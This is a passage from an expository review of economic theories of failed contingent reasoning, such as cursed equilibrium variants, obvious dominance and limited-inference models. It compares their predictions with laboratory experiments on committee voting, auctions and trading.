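and accepts if χ is above one half. Once she has seen the first trader accept, the cursed and correct beliefs are the same, so she declines whatever her χ.

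The same person can therefore succeed in one version and fail in the other without any change in χ. In the voting problem with seven red balls and q at one half, a voter with χ above about 0.6 wrongly votes Red when the computers' votes are hidden, but votes Blue after seeing a split. This threshold is lower than the original theory's 0.71 because voters also treat the two computers' votes as unrelated, which makes them expect a split too often.

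Partial cursedness makes the theory less realistic, because the calculation uses the correct beliefs that players supposedly neglect. Cohen and Li present it as a description of behaviour, not of how people think. They suggest that χ could instead be the share of people who are fully cursed, with everyone else reasoning correctly.

### Three experiments

Cohen and Li apply the fully cursed version to the experiments on pivotal voting, limit orders and revised auction bids. For the first two, the table compares its predictions with Cohen and Li's figures for what share of voters, or of the disputed trades, followed the correct strategy.

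| Choice | Standard equilibrium | Cursed equilibrium | Sequential cursed equilibrium | Correct in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote without seeing the other votes | Correct | Naive | Naive | 22% |
| Vote after seeing them | Correct | Naive | Correct | 76% |
| Limit order | Correct | Naive | Naive | 63% |
| Trade after seeing the price | Correct | Naive | Correct | 81% |

Of the three theories, only Cohen and Li's predicts a difference between the treatments. It predicts the direction correctly in both experiments, but the size less well. Under the theory, nobody should vote correctly without seeing the other votes, and everybody should after seeing a split. For limit orders, most of the disputed trades went against the prediction, though some of these traders may have been overreacting to their own signals.

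Ngangoué and Weizsäcker's estimates of how strongly traders responded to the price give a more detailed test. The theory implies a weight of 0 on an unseen price and 1 on a price the trader has seen, but the estimates were 0.60 and 1.85. Lowering χ would bring the theory closer to the first estimate but not the second, because the theory implies a weight of 1 on a seen price for any χ.

In Moser's auction, bidders learned whether their first bid had beaten their opponent's and could then bid again. In both the standard equilibrium and the original cursed equilibrium, everybody can repeat their first bid. In Cohen and Li's theory, a bidder with 5 points in her envelope first bids 35, which is her 5 points plus the other envelope's average of 30. If she learns that her bid was higher, she infers that her opponent has fewer than 5 points and lowers her bid to 7. If she learns that it was lower,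 she infers that her opponent has at least 5 points, which raises the average combined value of the envelopes to about 43, so she bids that amount.

Between 79% and 83% of bidders raised their bids after learning that they had lost, and between 42% and 90% lowered them after learning that they had won, depending on how much money they had. The theory offers an explanation for the harmful raises that Moser attributed partly to disappointment. Losing is good news about the other envelope, but a higher bid wins only if the opponent's bid is below it, and the bidder still overlooks what that would imply. Cohen and Li caution that this experiment is less suitable for testing an equilibrium theory because participants received no feedback. They also list a 2025 auction experiment by Nagel, Niederle and Vespa as consistent with their theory.

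### Auctions with a moving price

In standard models of clock auctions, the price changes continuously, which makes the full theory hard to apply. Cohen and Li therefore define a simpler version for these auctions, called clock cursed equilibrium. In this version, bidders account for everything the price has revealed so far but neglect what they would learn from winning later.

Applied to the auction for the higher of two signals between 0 and 10, their formulas give these bids for somebody with a signal of 4:

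| Format | Standard equilibrium | Fully cursed bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed bids, winner pays own bid | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| Falling clock | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Sealed bids, winner pays the other bid | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| Rising clock | 4.0 | 7.0 |

As the falling clock approaches 2, the bidder can tell that the rival's signal is below 4. The object is then worth exactly 4, and she makes no mistake. In the rising auction, she learns that a rival who is still bidding has a signal of at least 4, so she expects the object to be worth 7. But she overlooks that she will win only when the rival gives up, which is bad news about the object's value, so the rising price makes her overbid by more.

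The prediction for falling clocks matches the lower bids in Levin, Peck and Ivanov's active-clock auction, although bidders there moved only part of the way towards breaking even. With more than two bidders, the prediction for rising clocks applies when bidders cannot see one another leave, and Cohen and Li describe it as untested. If bidders can see every exit, the theory predicts that the winner's losses disappear as the number of bidders grows, provided that the highest signal then adds little to what the others reveal. This broadly agrees with the smaller losses in experiments with English auctions.

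### Framing, labels and games against chance

Cohen and Li's predictions depend only on the rules of the game, so they cannot explain why rewording a problem helps. In Esponda and Vespa's experiments, many people voted correctly when asked to suppose a split that had not yet happened. The theory treats this split as hypothetical and predicts that they will vote incorrectly.

Changing the names of actions, however, can change the prediction when it should not. Suppose the first trader in the three-state game, instead of choosing "accept" or "decline", chooses between "accept unless it is state 3" and "accept only in state 3". He picks the first option in every state. Because his choice no longer varies with his information, the second trader has no link between the two to neglect, and trade disappears. The original cursed equilibrium has the same problem. Cohen and Li advise researchers to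 use the customary names, such as the amount of a bid or the colour of a vote.

Another difficulty is that players can overlook their own influence on others. Suppose one player chooses B or R, and a second sees the choice and answers b or r. Both earn 2 from B and b, nothing from B and r, and 1 from R and r. The second player prefers to answer B with b and R with r, so the first should choose B. But a fully cursed first player who is choosing R expects the answer r whatever she does, so she sees no reason to switch. She makes this mistake even though nobody has private information. Cohen and Li propose a variant, causal sequential cursed equilibrium, in which players understand how their own actions affect what others do.

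The theory explains why people neglect what others know, but not why some of the difficulty with hypothetical events remains when no one else is involved. Because it never merges chance moves, it predicts that a person who faces only chance will make no mistakes. Yet in the company problem, Charness and Levin's buyers overbid even when cards replaced the seller, and Aina and colleagues' participants learned less from a hypothetical draw of a ball than from one they saw.

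### Players who learn too slowly

Fong, Lin and Palfrey (2023), in *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium*, extended the original theory in a different direction. Despite the similar name, their players make mistakes about actions they have seen as well as those they have not. At each stage, they give weight χ to the idea that everybody acts in the same average way whatever their private information. After seeing an action, they update too little:

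new belief = χ × old belief + (1 − χ) × the correct update of the old belief.

A fully cursed player never learns anything about others' private information from their actions.

In the three-state trading game, this theory predicts the same behaviour whether or not the second trader sees the first one accept. If she does, her estimate of the chance of state 2 rises from one half to

χ × ½ + (1 − χ) × 1 = 1 − χ/2,

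and she expects accepting to earn

(1 − χ/2) × (−1) + χ/2 × 3 = 2χ − 1.

If they move together, she thinks that the first trader accepts with probability 1 − χ/2 in state 2 and χ/2 in state 3. Her expected payoff is then

½ × (1 − χ/2) × (−1) + ½ × χ/2 × 3 = χ − ½.

In both versions, she accepts if χ is above one half. The second payoff is half the first because she expects the other trader to accept half the time. If she lost 2 instead of 1 from trading in state 2, the threshold would be 0.8 in both versions.

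The theory therefore cannot explain why people vote or trade better after seeing what others have done. Its advantage is in games where people gradually learn about one another. Fong and colleagues apply it to several kinds of game that other researchers had studied in the laboratory. In signalling games, where one player's action can reveal private information to another, varying χ changes the predictions in ways that agree with an experiment by Brandts and Holt.

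The theory also applies to committees that vote in two stages, with the winner of the first vote facing a third option. Each member knows only their own preferences. A member who is pivotal in the first vote could learn from the split how the others are likely to vote in the second. The original cursed equilibrium predicts no mistakes here, because the others' information does not affect how much a member values each option. Fong and colleagues predict that cursed members will more often vote for the option they prefer at each stage, without thinking ahead. This agrees with earlier experiments in which inexperienced voters voted this way when they did not know one another's preferences.

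These comparisons show that slow learning can account for several known results, but the experiments were not designed to separate it from other explanations. In the dirty faces game, for instance, players have to work out from another player's behavior whether their own face is dirty. Fong and colleagues suggest that mistakes there may arise because players fail to coordinate on how fast to learn, but they do not test this explanation directly.

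### Where the two theories disagree

*A Comparison of Cursed Sequential Equilibrium and Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (Fong, Lin and Palfrey, 2023) distinguishes the two theories with an example in which an announcer always reports truthfully whether the state is good or bad. The two states are equally likely. After the report, two people decide in turn whether to invest, and the announcer repeats the report before the second decision. Suppose that investing earns ½ in the good state and loses 1 in the bad one, and that χ is 0.75.

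In Fong and colleagues' theory, the first person to hear "good" puts the chance of the good state at 62.5%, which is too low to invest. The second person has heard the report twice, puts the chance at about 72%, and invests. In Cohen and Li's theory, both people are certain after the first report and invest.

The theories also give different predictions for a conflict between two countries. The first country is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only it knows which. It can make a threat, and the second country can then concede or escalate. If the second escalates, a strong first country attacks and a weak one backs down. The second country loses 1 if it concedes and 2 if a strong opponent attacks, but it gains 1 if the opponent backs down. It would gain 2 if a weak opponent attacked. A strong country always makes a threat. The table shows what else happens when players are fully cursed.

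| | Weak country makes a threat | Second country escalates after a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Standard equilibrium | 50% | 50% |
| Cohen and Li | 19% | 50% |
| Fong and colleagues | Never | Always |

In Fong and colleagues' theory, the second country learns nothing from a threat and thinks that strong and weak opponents are equally likely to attack. It therefore escalates every time, and weak countries stop making threats. In Cohen and Li's theory, the second country correctly infers the probability that a threat came from a strong opponent. But it still thinks that strong and weak opponents are equally likely to attack, so it overestimates the benefit of escalating. Weak countries then make fewer threats, until the second country is again indifferent between escalating and conceding.

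With three or more players, the theories can differ even if everyone moves at once. Suppose two people each choose blue or red to match their own private colour, and their colours agree 80% of the time. A third person wins by naming the colour they both chose, or by saying "mixed" if they chose differently. In Fong and colleagues' theory, the third person knows how often the choices agree and names a colour, which wins 40% of the time. In Cohen and Li's theory, a fully cursed third person treats the two choices as independent and says "mixed", believing this will win half the time, when it actually wins 20% of the time.

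This extra mistake may help explain behavior in Esponda and Vespa's voting treatment in which the computers knew nothing about the ball. The computers never both voted Blue, so voting Red could not help. A voter who treated the computers' votes as independent would think they might both vote Blue. With eight red balls in the jar and q at one half, a fully cursed voter in Cohen and Li's theory would wrongly vote Red, while one in Fong and colleagues' theory would not.

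Cohen and Li's theory fits better in most of the experiments that compare seen and unseen actions, but not in Carrillo and Palfrey's bargaining experiment. When the asset's value was the average of the two signals, buyers who saw the seller's price behaved as if it revealed nothing about the seller's signal. In Cohen and Li's theory, buyers infer what they can from a price they have seen, so no value of χ produces this behaviour. In Fong and colleagues' theory, a χ close to 1 does.

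## Theories in which people stop short in a chain of inference

The theories in the last two sections attribute mistakes to people neglecting what others know. They therefore predict no mistakes in a second-price auction with private values, where rivals' information does not affect what the object is worth to a bidder. Each bidder should bid their own valuation, whatever the others do. Many people do not, though they bid closer to their valuation when they can watch the price rise. Another group of theories explains this by supposing that people cannot work through the consequences of each possible event, whether or not anybody has private information.

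### Worst case against best case

*Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) introduced obvious dominance, the test that the Ohio State experiment applied to wages. For strategies that unfold over time, one obviously dominates another if its worst result is at least as good as the other's best, judged at the first point where they prescribe different actions. Ordinary dominance is easier to satisfy because it only compares the two strategies within each case.

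Suppose an object is worth $10 to a bidder. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, a bid of $10 may lose and earn nothing, while a bid of $11 may win at $6 and earn $4. Bidding $10 is therefore not obviously dominant, though it is dominant in the ordinary sense, because whenever a bid of $11 would win at $6, a bid of $10 would too. In an ascending auction, staying until $10 is obviously dominant. A bidder who sees a price of $7 can quit and earn nothing, or stay until $10 and earn nothing at worst. Above $10, quitting earns nothing, and staying can't earn more than that.

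Li considers a person who knows every result that each bid might lead to but cannot match up the results of different bids, and so cannot reason that "if $11 would win at $6, so would $10". Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when this person can recognise it as dominant.

He tested the idea with 144 students in groups of four. Half the groups played ten rounds of the sealed-bid auction and the other half ten rounds of the ascending one. Each group then played ten rounds of an unfamiliar variant, in which the highest bidder won only if their bid exceeded the second-highest by more than a random amount of up to $3, and then paid the second-highest bid plus that amount. The table shows the average gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest valuation, which would be zero if everybody bid correctly.

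| Auction | Sealed bids | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, rounds 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Standard, rounds 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Unfamiliar variant, rounds 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| Unfamiliar variant, rounds 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |

All four differences are statistically significant. They are also large, since a winner in the standard auction should earn only about $4 on average.

### What makes the clock easier

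In an ascending auction, unlike a sealed-bid one, bidders watch a clock, act while it runs and see their rivals leave. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch separated these differences in an experiment, which they summarise in *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*. They repeated Li's two auctions in Berlin and added three intermediate formats. In one, people submitted sealed bids, then watched a clock rise and were dropped out automatically when it reached their bid. In another, people chose when to leave as the clock rose but could not see when rivals left.

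After the first three rounds, the improvement from sealed bids to the full ascending auction broke down as follows:

| Change | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|
| Replaying the sealed bids on a clock | about 50% |
| Letting people act while the clock runs | 12% |
| Showing when rivals leave | almost 40% |

Only the second change makes the right strategy obviously dominant, and its effect was not statistically significant. The replay helped most. Without it, about 40% of sealed bids eventually exceeded the bidder's valuation by more than €1, compared with fewer than 20% in every other format. People seem to have learned from watching how a bid played out, even though they could no longer change it.

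Li's theory fits the first round better, before anybody had seen a replay. People who acted on a live clock missed their valuations by an average of €6 to €10, compared with €12 to €15 for those who submitted sealed bids. Familiarity with live auctions could explain this, and people in the unfamiliar variant did no better with a live clock even at the start, though they had already played ten rounds of the standard auction by then.

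### An obviously dominant vote that most people miss

Obvious dominance fails more plainly in the simplified committee vote that Esponda and Vespa used to test the sure-thing principle. The computers both voted White unless the ball was black, in which case they split, so a vote for Black always won the full $5. A vote for White won it only 70% of the time. Black was therefore obviously dominant, yet about 85% of participants voted White. (In the 2014 version, both computers could be wrong together, so even the right vote could earn nothing and was dominant only in the ordinary sense.)

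One defence is that Li's imagined person already knows what each vote can lead to. A real voter has to work this out from the ball's possible colours and the computers' rule, which is the kind of thinking an obviously dominant strategy is meant to make unnecessary. This defence is only partial, because most people still voted White after Esponda and Vespa laid out the payoffs for them.

### People who compare ranges of payoffs

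Second-price auctions show a different weakness of obvious dominance. It rules out no sealed bid at all, however foolish. Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2020), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, make the idea more precise by limiting which beliefs a person considers. The person prefers option f to option g only if

lowest expected payoff of f > highest expected payoff of g,

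where the two sides cover every belief in a set. The sets for f and g may differ, but the simplest version uses the same one for both. If it contains every possible belief, this is a strict form of obvious dominance.

For example, suppose a bidder values the object at $10 and the highest rival bid is either $6 or $14. A bid of $10 wins only against the $6 bid and earns $4. A bid of $15 always wins, earning $4 against the $6 bid and losing $4 against the $14 bid.

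| Believed chance that the rival bid is $6 | Expected payoff of bidding $10 | Expected payoff of bidding $15 | Does she rule out $15? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | $1.60 to $2.40 | −$0.80 to $0.80 | Yes |
| 30% to 70% | $1.20 to $2.80 | −$1.60 to $1.60 | No |
| 0% to 100% | $0 to $4 | −$4 to $4 | No |

In the second row, bidding $10 is better under every belief. The bidder fails to see this because she judges the honest bid as if rivals were likely to bid high and the aggressive bid as if they were likely to bid low. Echenique and colleagues prove that the bids she cannot rule out form an unbroken range around her valuation, and that this range never grows when she considers fewer beliefs.

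An experimenter could measure these ranges by finding the prices at which a person would sell and buy each bet. The smallest sure payment she would accept for a bet she owns is its highest expected payoff, and the largest she would give up to get the bet is its lowest. For the bidder in the second row, these prices for an honest bid would be $2.80 and $1.20. With enough bets of this kind, the experimenter could work out her beliefs. But the gap between the prices would not show that she has trouble with contingencies, because an older model by Truman Bewley predicts the same gap for a cautious person who compares options state by state. The two models differ when she can exchange one bet for another that pays more in every state, which she always does in Bewley's model but may refuse to do in Echenique and colleagues' model.

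The committee vote is also hard to explain with this model. Voting Black is worth $5 whatever the voter believes, and voting White is worth $5 times the chance of a white ball. Anyone sure that this chance is below, say, 90% should vote Black, and participants knew that it was 70%.

### Missed implications

Perhaps voters know the odds but overlook how one fact implies another. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2020), in *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, build a theory on statements instead of states of the world. A person may fail to see that one statement implies another, and a researcher can detect this from how she values bets. If she sees that A implies B, she should not value a bet that pays when B is true any more if it also pays when A is true, whatever else the bet pays on.

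They illustrate the method with a well-known problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which people read about Linda, an outspoken woman with a history of activism. Eighty-five percent ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more likely than "Linda is a bank teller", although it cannot be. These people may have taken the shorter statement to mean that Linda is a teller but not a feminist, or they may have read "and" as "or". People who read "and" as "or" would pay nothing to add "Linda is a bank teller" to a bet on the longer statement, because her being a teller would already make that statement true. People who took the shorter statement to mean that she is not a feminist would pay something to add it.

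In their version of the committee vote, the correct colour is equally likely to be red or blue, and the voter has a private signal that is right two thirds of the time. The computers can disagree only if the colour is blue. After a red signal, red is twice as likely as blue. A voter who thinks the colour has no bearing on whether her vote decides the outcome applies the same odds to the case in which it does, and votes red. Once she sees the computers disagree, she can rule out red, and she votes blue.

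She could do this without realising that a split makes her vote decisive. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin distinguish learning a fact, which rules out states, from realising an implication, which corrects her picture of the states themselves. They think that voters who see a split do both, and suggest checking whether these voters still value extending a bet on "blue" so that it also pays when their vote decides. That check cannot separate the two kinds of learning, because a bet on blue is already certain to win after a split, so extending it adds nothing. A bet on "my vote decides" would be more informative, because only someone who has realised what a split means for her own vote would treat it as certain to win.

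The distinction helps explain why so many participants in the 2014 voting experiment knew what a split implied but gave bad advice for a blind vote. They may have seen that a split means the ball is blue without seeing that a decisive vote means a split. Voters who correctly answered that their vote could not matter if the ball was red, but kept voting badly, are harder to explain, because their answer is equivalent to saying that a decisive vote means a blue ball. The theory can accommodate them because it allows for people accepting a statement in one form and missing it in another, but it then rules out very little unless somebody observes the bets.

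Missed implications can also make a good option look uncertain. Suppose a bidder in a second-price auction does not see that her bid does not affect the price she pays. If she bids $10 against a rival's $6, she thinks she might pay anything from $6 to $10, so she thinks a bid of $8 might save her money. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin use this to explain overbidding, but it seems to better explain the low bids that beginners made in the Berlin experiment.

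### Beliefs that travel only a few links

Ellis and Spiegler are more specific about where people stop. They represent a problem as a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects. For an auction with two bidders, the graph is

my signal → my bid → who wins ← rival's bid ← rival's signal.

The bidder knows her own signal and bid, and the other three variables are hypothetical. A careful bidder works along the graph one variable at a time, finding the chance of winning with her bid, then the rival's likely bid if she wins, and then the signal behind that bid. At each step, she uses her earlier inferences in the same way as what she knows.

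In their main example, the bidder can follow at most two links from something known and none from something hypothetical. She judges her chance of winning correctly because it is one link from her own bid. The rival's bid is two links away, but she can learn nothing about it from her own bid unless she also supposes that she has won, and she draws no conclusions from suppositions. The rival's signal is too many links away for her to infer anything about it.

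In this example, two bidders compete for an object worth the sum of their signals, and each signal is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 10. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. One bidder has a signal of 4 and considers bidding 8. The rival bids twice their own signal, as in equilibrium.

| | Correct belief | Limited belief |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 40% | 40% |
| Rival's average signal if she wins | 2 | 5 |
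| Average value of the object if she wins | 6 | 9 |
| Average price if she wins | 4 | 10 |

If she learns that the rival has bid 4, the rival's signal is only one link away from a known variable. She can now work out that the signal is 2, so the object is worth 6 and she would pay 4. Her belief is correct, although her reasoning ability has not changed. Ellis and Spiegler use this to represent an ascending auction. This is a simplification, because a bidder with a single rival learns when that rival will leave only once the auction is over.

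The example has an odd consequence that they do not discuss. The bidder overestimates the price as well as the value, and thinks that neither depends on whether she wins. She therefore expects to earn

chance of winning × (her signal + 5 − 10).

She bids as little as she can when her signal is below 5, to be sure of losing, and as much as she can when it is above 5, to be sure of winning. Moser's participants faced almost the same auction and made the opposite mistakes, bidding too much when their envelope held little and too little when it held a lot.

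A small change in where the bidder stops corrects the prediction. If she can infer the rival's bid from winning but cannot infer the rival's signal from that bid, she gets the price right but still expects the other signal to be 5, so she bids her own signal plus 5. This is the naive bid, and it produces both of the mistakes that Moser found. The theory allows people to stop at either step, so its prediction depends heavily on where the researcher assumes they stop.

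### One company or two

In the company problem, the graph for a single company is

price → acceptance ← value.

The buyer can't infer anything about the value from the price unless she also supposes that the owner accepts. With two companies of known value, the graph has an arrow from the price to each owner's acceptance, and the buyer never has to reason from one hypothetical variable to another. Ellis and Spiegler can therefore use the shape of the graph to explain why a second company helps, whereas Martínez-Marquina and colleagues attribute the improvement to certainty itself.

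The account explains people's beliefs but not their offers. A buyer who does not connect acceptance with the company's value reasons like the fully cursed buyer, who rightly offers 20 when the possible values are 20 and 120. An offer of 120 would look better only if she expected the company to be worth more than 220 to her, and even the more valuable company is worth only 180 to her. The account also doesn't explain people's many bad offers when both companies were certain.

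Ellis and Spiegler find the same graph in the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, and the host opens another that he knows has no prize behind it. The contestant may then switch to the remaining door. The door the host opens depends on both her pick and where the prize is. If she reasons from the opened door but forgets that her pick limited the host's choice, the two closed doors seem equally likely to hide the prize. Switching wins two thirds of the time, but Ellis and Spiegler report that most participants in an experiment by Friedman (1998) did not switch. The contestant has already seen everything she needs, so her difficulty lies in combining two causes of what she saw rather than in conditioning on a hypothetical event.

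### Predictions that separate the theories

Limited beliefs can account for the committee vote that most people get wrong despite an obviously dominant choice. A vote for White makes the majority White for certain, which is correct 70% of the time. A vote for Black makes the majority White 70% of the time and Black 30% of the time. A voter who does not link the majority to the ball's colour expects it to be correct with probability

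0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58,

so she votes White. The true figure is 100%, because the majority turns Black exactly when the ball is black. If she sees the computers split, she can infer the colour directly and votes Black.

Theories based on attention alone do not predict this mistake. In theories of salience, people give too much weight to the states in which their options' payoffs differ most. The two votes pay differently only when the computers split, so salience should draw voters to that case. In theories of sparsity, people ignore whatever matters least to their choice. Only the split makes one vote better than the other, so voters should not ignore it. Changing the weights on the states cannot explain a vote for White either, since Black pays at least as much in every state. An explanation requires that the voter misunderstand the link between the votes and the ball.

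In Li's theory, seeing rivals leave an auction should make no difference when values are private, because staying until the price reaches one's valuation is obviously dominant with or without this information. If knowing rivals' bids helps, as Ellis and Spiegler suppose, seeing rivals leave should matter. In the Berlin auctions, it accounted for almost 40% of the improvement. Neither theory explains why a replay of bids that people could no longer change helped even more.

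Ellis and Spiegler also construct a game in which their theory differs from cursed beliefs. A project needs one player's effort and the approval of two others in turn. The first of these approves only if conditions are good and the second only if they are bad, and both are almost certain to know which. One of them will therefore nearly always block the project. A player with limited beliefs may update separately about each of them and miss the conflict. If she has a favourable signal that is right 70% of the time, she puts the chance that conditions are good and both approve at

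0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 14.7%.

She makes the effort if it costs less than this share of the project's benefit. A player with cursed beliefs never makes the effort, and neither does anyone who reasons consistently from a single mistaken graph, provided the others are reliable enough.

Ellis and Spiegler propose a simpler test that involves no other players. Their experiments are based on Kakuro, a puzzle in which people fill a grid so that rows and columns add up to given totals. For example, a row of two cells might add up to 10 and a column of two cells to 8, with one cell shared. A hint that the shared cell is 3 lets the solver infer the other two, 7 and 5, directly from the totals. A hint that the other cell in the row is 7 is just as informative, but the solver must first infer the shared 3 and then use it to find the 5. With limited beliefs, the first hint should help more. Sequential cursed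 equilibrium predicts no mistakes with either hint, because nobody else's behaviour is involved. Obvious dominance also predicts no difference between the hints, because the right answer is certain to win in both cases.
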